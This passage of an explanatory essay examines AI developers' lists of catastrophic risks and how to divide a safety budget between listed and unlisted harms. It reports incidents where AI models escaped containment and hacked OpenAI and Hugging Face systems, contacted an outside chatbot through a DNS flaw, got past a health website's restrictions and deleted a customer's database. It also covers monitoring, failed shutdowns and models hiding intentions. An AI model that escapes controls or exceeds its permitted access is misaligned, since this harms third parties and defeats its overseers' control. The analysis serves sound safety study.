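Later that month, OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of ChatGPT. Keeping persuasion on the list would probably not have stopped that release. OpenAI's 2023 rules allowed it to release any model that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and it had rated GPT-4o, the model behind the flattering version, at the bottom of "medium" for persuasion. The persuasion rating also measured how well a model could change people's minds, but the flattering version did harm by agreeing with them.

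OpenAI brought persuasion back under another name because of the EU. In May 2026 it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with the EU Code and SB 53. The document lists "harmful manipulation" alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI defines three tiers of danger for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because the area is so new, although it had published four grades of persuasion in 2023.

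Testing a model before release may reveal little about manipulation, as OpenAI argues. No test of a model's writing would have detected the local staff and respectable front behind the Russian operation in Bolivia. OpenAI prefers to watch for misuse after release, which is also how it found that campaign. But its examples of manipulation are organised campaigns, such as influence operations and election interference, and don't include a lonely user coming to depend on a chatbot.

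Of the 11 documented harms from language models graded earlier, OpenAI's 2023 list touched on three: cyberattacks, influence operations and fraud. The 2025 list covers only cyberattacks. The 2026 document covers cyberattacks and influence operations, as well as the agent that deleted a customer's database, if that counts as loss of control. These matches are generous judgements, because the documented cases were far milder than the catastrophes OpenAI had in mind.

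### Whether the lists changed before or after the harm

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI, adding harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The category covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. Two months earlier, the EU had published its Code with manipulation on the compulsory list, and Google had agreed to sign it. The Code may therefore have influenced the addition as much as Google DeepMind's own research did.

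| Change | Date | Harm already documented |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tracks persuasion | December 2023 | A chatbot had encouraged a man who planned to kill the Queen |
| OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement as a separate risk | April 2025 | None |
| OpenAI drops persuasion | April 2025 | OpenAI had exposed several influence operations |
| Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation | September 2025 | Influence operations and delusions, but nothing on the scale it describes |
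| OpenAI lists harmful manipulation for legal purposes | May 2026 | As above, with more cases |
| The EU bans nudification apps | July 2026, applying from December | Criminal convictions and millions of images |

Developers have been willing to list extreme risks before anyone was hurt. The clearest case is self-improvement, which OpenAI listed because it feared that AI research might speed up until people could no longer oversee it. Rules for more ordinary harms have tended to come after those harms occurred.

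A company can also catch a harm that its framework doesn't formally cover, as Anthropic did with cyberattacks. In 2025 Anthropic's policy named cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no threshold for them. That year the company discovered both the criminal who used Claude for extortion and the Chinese group that used it for hacking. It found them by monitoring how people used its models, which doesn't require a threshold, but only after the attackers had broken into some of their targets.

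### The EU's ban on nudification apps

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, contains a short list of banned practices. The original 2024 list banned building face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying photographs from the internet, as Clearview AI had done, but it didn't ban apps that turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a nude one. The Act dealt with deepfakes mainly by requiring labels, which don't help a schoolgirl whose classmates are sharing a fake nude picture of her.

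The EU added the ban through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the European Commission, the ban began to apply in December. It also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

The ban came about nine years after pornographic deepfakes began circulating in 2017, but only about 11 months after Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images around New Year 2026, which is quick for European legislation. Most of the delay therefore came from the years when the harm was known but had too low a political priority, and a better search for unknown risks would not have shortened it.

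### The duty to look further

The EU Code comes closest to a legal duty to search for unlisted harms. It is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it must assess the four risks it names. They must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decide which are "systemic", roughly meaning that a very capable model could spread the harm widely. The Code's examples of these other risks include those to public mental health and from intimate images made without consent, so developers would at least discuss dependence on chatbots and sexual deepfakes.

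The developer decides which risks the search has found. OpenAI's compliance document describes a broad process that draws on the company's own research, outside experts and government agencies, but the process identified only the four risks that the Code already requires developers to cover. The document is a public summary, so the full version may contain more. So far, there is little evidence that the duty to search has lengthened companies' lists.

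SB 53 contains no such duty. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident and by one of the routes in the table. An incident that killed 1,000 people by some other route would fall outside this definition.

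### The July 2026 escape

A company can be unprepared even for a risk that its framework lists. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, an unreleased OpenAI model got past the controls that kept it off the internet. It broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI had warned 15 months earlier, in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, that a model good at hacking might bypass its containment and monitoring.

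*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do and that "for AI, you should expect the unexpected." OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model at the time.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. It had extended its monitoring to all trial-and-error training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to halt the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly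 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

The broader approach appeared on 18 November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It is organised by the stages of a model's life, whereas the Preparedness Framework is organised by risk. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes three stages, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next:

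- In research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust its training methods to prevent harm.
- When staff start using the model in their work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so its own behaviour matters more.
- After public release, OpenAI also investigates misuse that its automatic safeguards missed.

OpenAI also says it will investigate every failure of a safeguard, even if no one was hurt, and any employee can propose that it make an incident public.

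Safeguards of this kind can work against a danger that isn't on a list. In September, an AI agent in training found a flaw in the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, although it took two and a half hours to stop the work. Nobody had to predict that route, because the monitoring checked for any contact with the internet.

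This protection has limits. The monitors also work from a list, though it is one of behaviours rather than harms: unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. After release, the investigators look for users linked to cyberattacks, biological weapons, the copying of OpenAI's models, or models that misbehave. Containment also does little about the harms of conversation, because a chatbot cut off from the internet still talks to its user.

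### Open-ended red teaming

Red teaming means attacking or probing a system to find its faults. Developers usually give the testers a target, such as getting a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Simeon Campos and colleagues propose adding open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has specified. A developer would begin with the risks already described in the literature, use the testers to find others, and work out step by step how each could lead to harm.

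Searching for unlisted risks is still unusual. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies nine features that companies' policies share, including regular updating but not this kind of search. The EU Code does call for some open-ended testing to reveal unexpected behaviour. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which builds on the proposal by Campos and colleagues, scores 12 companies' frameworks in four areas, one of which is risk identification.

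Testing for unlisted harms might well have revealed prompt injection, the hijacking of an AI assistant by hidden instructions, because a curious tester with an email assistant could have discovered it in an afternoon. Testers would have been much less likely to predict that magazines would receive more AI-written stories than they could handle, since each story is harmless and the damage comes from the number of people sending them. Dependence on chatbots would also have been hard to predict. A tester might notice that a chatbot flatters people, but would then have to guess how that affects someone who is lonely.

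Someone also has to act on a new harm once it is found. If testers at OpenAI had reported in 2024 that a chatbot encouraged delusions, the company's framework would have required action only if the finding met its standard for catastrophic risk.

### The argument over short lists

Developers have good reasons to keep their lists short. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it wanted to "go deep" on a compact set of risks, and in 2025 that a high bar would give the most serious ones the attention they deserve. A team that has to measure hundreds of risks before each release will measure most of them badly. Testable thresholds also make it harder for a company to explain away an inconvenient result.

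The best evidence for this view is how OpenAI handled the risk of cyberattacks in 2026. On 7 August it decided that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level, and it immediately required monitoring whenever the model used tools. By September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. A vague promise to consider all risks would probably not have made a company slow down its most important product.

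Critics object that no one is responsible for a harm outside the list. This isn't literally true at OpenAI, where other teams work on misuse, emotional well-being and the rules for how its models behave, but none of the company's five tests requires it to hold back a model because of those problems. Responsibility can be unclear even for the listed risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for its framework. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

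The disagreement is mostly about the fifth test, which excludes harms that a company can fix after they appear. Excluding them makes sense if somebody notices them early and has the authority to act. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT within days, which supports the test. But four months later the company acknowledged that its safeguards could still weaken in long conversations, and by then hundreds of millions of people were using the product every week.

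## How to divide a safety budget between listed and unlisted harms

A safety budget is everything a developer gives up to reduce harm. It includes money, computing power, staff and testing time, as well as delays and limits on who can use a product and what it can do. In the summer of 2026, after its model broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It said the new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI won't bill customers for the extra computing power its new monitoring uses, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

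A developer can spend its safety budget on a targeted safeguard, such as a filter for questions about nerve agents, or on a general one, such as a fast way to shut a model down whatever it is doing.

### The argument for a reserve

The case for reserving part of the budget for general safeguards has four steps:

1. Past risk lists left out harms that later occurred.
2. Today's lists probably do too.
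3. Some safeguards reduce harms that nobody has predicted.
4. Developers should therefore reserve part of the budget for those safeguards.

There is good evidence that past lists were incomplete. Five of the 28 documented harms were on no early list. For social media, self-driving cars and language models, a company that relied on only the best single list would have had no warning of a third of the harms.

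It is harder to show that today's lists are incomplete, because the pooled lists for language models covered all 11 later harms. But those harms emerged within about five years, and the technology is now changing faster. In an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) report that the errors OpenAI's models make in predicting text have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. In a personal essay, the OpenAI strategist Ball (2026, *The Silent Consensus*) expects AI to soon acquire another capability as useful to attackers as finding software flaws is now.

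The four records may not transfer to far more capable AI. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki warned in September that AI is becoming harder for people to understand and control, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). That could raise the share of unlisted harms above the past 18%, but many more specialists now look for dangers, which could lower it. The 18% also counts every harm equally, though the incitement in Myanmar alone may have caused more deaths than the other 27 harms combined.

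Asking what might have reduced those five harms is one way to test whether general safeguards work against unpredicted ones. The answers below are judgements made with hindsight.

| Harm on no early list | General safeguard that might have helped | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement ranking promotes angry political posts | Try the ranking on some users first and ask what they think of the posts | The company may profit from the angry posts |
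| X's feed shifts political opinions | Compare users' opinions in a similar trial | Some effects last after the feed is switched off |
| People use Facebook to incite mass violence | Expand in a country only as fast as staff can handle reports of abuse | The company grows more slowly |
| Foreign operatives deceive voters | Look for fake accounts, whatever their purpose | Skilled operators hide |
| A driverless car drags a pedestrian | Keep the car still after any crash until a person has checked it | The car may block traffic |

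Each harm has a plausible safeguard, so the third step is reasonable. The fourth step doesn't automatically follow, because a general safeguard deserves funding only if it prevents more harm than the same resources would elsewhere.

### A worked allocation

The expected loss from a harm is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose a developer faces a total expected loss of 100 points, 70 from listed harms and 30 from unlisted ones, and can afford one of two safeguards that cost the same. The targeted safeguard halves the expected loss from one listed harm, from 8 points to 4. The general safeguard cuts the expected loss from every harm by 6%, which removes 6 points in total, 4.2 from listed harms and 1.8 from unlisted ones.

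All these numbers are invented, so it matters how easily the ranking reverses.

| Assumption changed | Targeted safeguard removes | General safeguard removes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.0 | General |
| Unlisted harms carry 10% of the loss, not 30% | 4.0 | 6.0 | General |
| The general safeguard does nothing about unlisted harms | 4.0 | 4.2 | General |
| It cuts all losses by 3%, not 6% | 4.0 | 3.0 | Targeted |
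| It cuts unlisted losses by 6% but listed ones by only 2% | 4.0 | 3.2 | Targeted |
| It also delays benefits worth 3 points | 4.0 | 3.0 (net) | Targeted |
| The listed harm is worth 14 points, not 8 | 7.0 | 6.0 | Targeted |

The share of loss from unlisted harms matters only if the general safeguard works better on one kind of harm than the other. For example, a monitor may reduce listed harms less because existing filters already catch most of the ones it would find. If the monitor cuts unlisted losses by 6% and listed losses by 2%, it is the better choice only if unlisted harms account for more than half of the loss.

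The 6% is the least reliable number. A developer can test a filter by asking a model thousands of dangerous questions, but can't run the same test for dangers that nobody has described. If the true figure is below 4%, the general safeguard is worse than the targeted one. For example, if 6% and 1% seem equally likely, the general safeguard removes 3.5 points on average, so the targeted one is better.

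A larger budget can pay for both targeted and general safeguards. Suppose expected losses total 100 points, the four largest listed harms account for 20, 14, 8 and 6 of them, and one unit of budget can halve any of the four. The first unit spent on general safeguards cuts all remaining losses by 6%, and the second by 3%. A developer with two units should halve the two largest listed harms, which leaves 83 points of expected loss. A third unit should go to general safeguards, where it would remove about 5 points, compared with 4 from halving the 8-point harm. A fourth should go to the 8-point harm, because a second unit of general safeguards would remove only about 2 points.

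So this developer should put one unit of a four-unit budget into general safeguards, but none of a two-unit budget, even though unlisted harms account for 30% of the loss in both cases. The right amount to spend on general safeguards depends on what the next unit would achieve, and there is no reason for it to match unlisted harms' share of the loss.

### Gradual and sudden harms

Monitoring and withdrawal work best when damage builds up slowly. Suppose an update to a chatbot harms 100 people a week. If nobody notices for a year, it harms 5,200 people. If the company notices the problem and withdraws the update after four weeks, the total is 400, or 92% fewer, even if nobody predicted the harm.

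Detecting harm quickly doesn't help if all the damage comes at once. If a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, noticing the next day won't undo the release. Only limits set beforehand can help, such as withholding the capability, restricting who can use it, or keeping the model off the internet.

The difference can reverse the ranking in the worked example. Suppose monitoring removes 10% of gradual losses and none of the sudden ones. If gradual harms make up 60 of the 100 points, monitoring removes 6 points, which is more than the targeted safeguard removes. If they make up 30, monitoring removes only 3 points, which is less than the safeguard removes. A developer who thinks most of the expected loss comes from sudden catastrophes should therefore spend less on monitoring and more on limits.

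Some gradual harms are also irreversible. A person may come to depend on a chatbot over months and then die by suicide. Withdrawing a product works only if somebody notices the harm in time, the company still controls the product, and the damage stops when the product is gone. A developer can't withdraw copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### How well general safeguards have worked

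OpenAI and Anthropic both now release some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). There is little evidence that staged release prevents harm. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse during GPT-2's staged release in 2019, but that doesn't show that the delay prevented misuse.

A small release is also unlikely to reveal rare harms. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 typical users would include an average of less than one such person a week, while a trial with 100,000 would include about 70. A trial limited to business partners is even less likely to show how a chatbot affects lonely teenagers.

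**Monitoring** has a better record. Anthropic used it to catch a criminal who was using Claude for extortion, and OpenAI used it to find several influence operations, though usually after some damage was done. Monitoring a model in training partly depends on reading its written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that this reasoning may not reflect what drives the model's behaviour. Pachocki told Fortune that OpenAI's training is meant to minimise the chance that its models learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

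The best test of the ability to stop a model came on 20 September 2026, when OpenAI's monitoring caught a model contacting an outside chatbot but the model kept running for hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a staff member acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The automatic shutdown, a simpler step than the monitoring, then failed, and someone eventually had to stop the run by hand.

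OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, and said it would restart that model's training from scratch. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now trains models offline and has a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to detect a problem. If detection again took 15 minutes and the order followed at once, the model would run for about 16 minutes. That is much shorter than nearly three hours, but still long enough for a fast program to do damage.

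Anthropic told Axios that its safeguards prevent behaviour that might require such a pause. That claim needs more evidence, because TechSpot reports that Anthropic has admitted its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

Governments could also have the power to stop a model, but some proposals limit that power to listed risks. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft that would let the US government block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. Anthropic calls its proposals sensible, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop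 a dangerous model than it is today. A closed list protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but it would leave officials unable to use this power against an unlisted danger.

**Incident reporting.** Anyone can report a harm that isn't on a list. Neither RAND nor NHTSA had listed the danger of robotaxis passing stopped school buses, for example, but an investigation led Waymo to recall its cars before the company had reported any collision, though the fix may not have worked.

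Reporting works only if companies do it promptly and honestly. Cruise left the most important fact out of its reports. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government health statistics website, and TechSpot reports that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records.

A developer that must pay for any damage its models do has a reason to look for harms that no regulator has named. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a discussion draft in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This rule seems to fit the break-in at Hugging Face well, but it fits less well when the victim is the developer's own customer, such as the man whose database Replit's agent deleted.

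Liability has changed products before. Meta agreed to cap children's daily use as part of a $17 billion settlement, but only many years after researchers first listed addiction as a risk. Liability also gives weaker protection against catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If it has $100 billion and causes $1 trillion in damage, the victims or the public bear the other 90%. Compulsory insurance could spread that cost, and insurers could demand safety measures. But insurers usually set prices from past claims, which don't exist for unlisted harms.

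### Limits on capability

A more drastic general safeguard is to limit how capable AI becomes. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed this on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if a company didn't.

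They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every word that actually comes next a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If the probability is one in five, the perplexity is 5, so lower is better. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's proposal on behalf of Anthropic but raised three objections, which 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) summarises. One is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a general measure of capability, against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first even though it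 was the weaker model.

Kaplan also argues that companies could make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to any text containing that letter. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

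Kaplan also worries that a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track models' capability after all their training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

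Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit was in force, so progress could jump if someone then lifted or broke it. They still support the proposal, preferably with an independent judge and restrictions on unused methods, because even a temporary delay gives people more time. The proposal seems reasonable as one measure among several, but a limit on perplexity alone would leave too much of a model's capability uncontrolled.

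The four records offer little support for capability limits. None of the five unlisted harms happened because a system was too capable, and the Cruise car dragged a woman because its software was too limited to tell where she was. The case for these limits depends on sudden, irreversible harms from much more capable AI, for which no record exists.

### Objections to a reserve

A company can make general safeguards specific enough to test. It can measure how long it takes to stop a model or how much of the model's activity it monitors. It can also hold unannounced drills, which might have exposed the broken shutdown before September. Some critics find general safeguards too vague to be useful. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls Altman and Brockman's proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That criticism is fair until somebody sets a number.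 A developer should be reluctant to pay for a general safeguard that nobody can test with measurements, drills or something similar.

A stronger objection is that a reserve takes resources from known victims. More than half of the 28 documented harms happened despite a fairly accurate warning. If a company hasn't yet dealt with a large listed harm that has a proven remedy, it should usually do that first, as the developer with two units of budget did. After that, a reserve takes less from known victims than the objection suggests, because general safeguards protect them too. In the original example, 70% of the general safeguard's benefit came from reducing listed harms.

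The mere possibility of an unlisted harm isn't enough to justify restricting a product, because nobody can rule out such harms for any product, and restrictions can do unforeseen damage too. If Waymo's cars really have 85% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a city that banned them as a precaution would have more injured people. Even Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of an unforeseen catastrophe supports a particular restriction only to the extent that the restriction would lower that chance.

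Evidence that safeguards are failing can justify more caution, and so can a decision that nobody can undo, such as letting people download a model. Restrictions should also come with a condition for ending them. For example, work paused by OpenAI in September was to resume once the company had confirmed its fixes and finished further attacks on its own systems. Altman and Brockman say their limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but they haven't said who would decide when the methods had improved enough.
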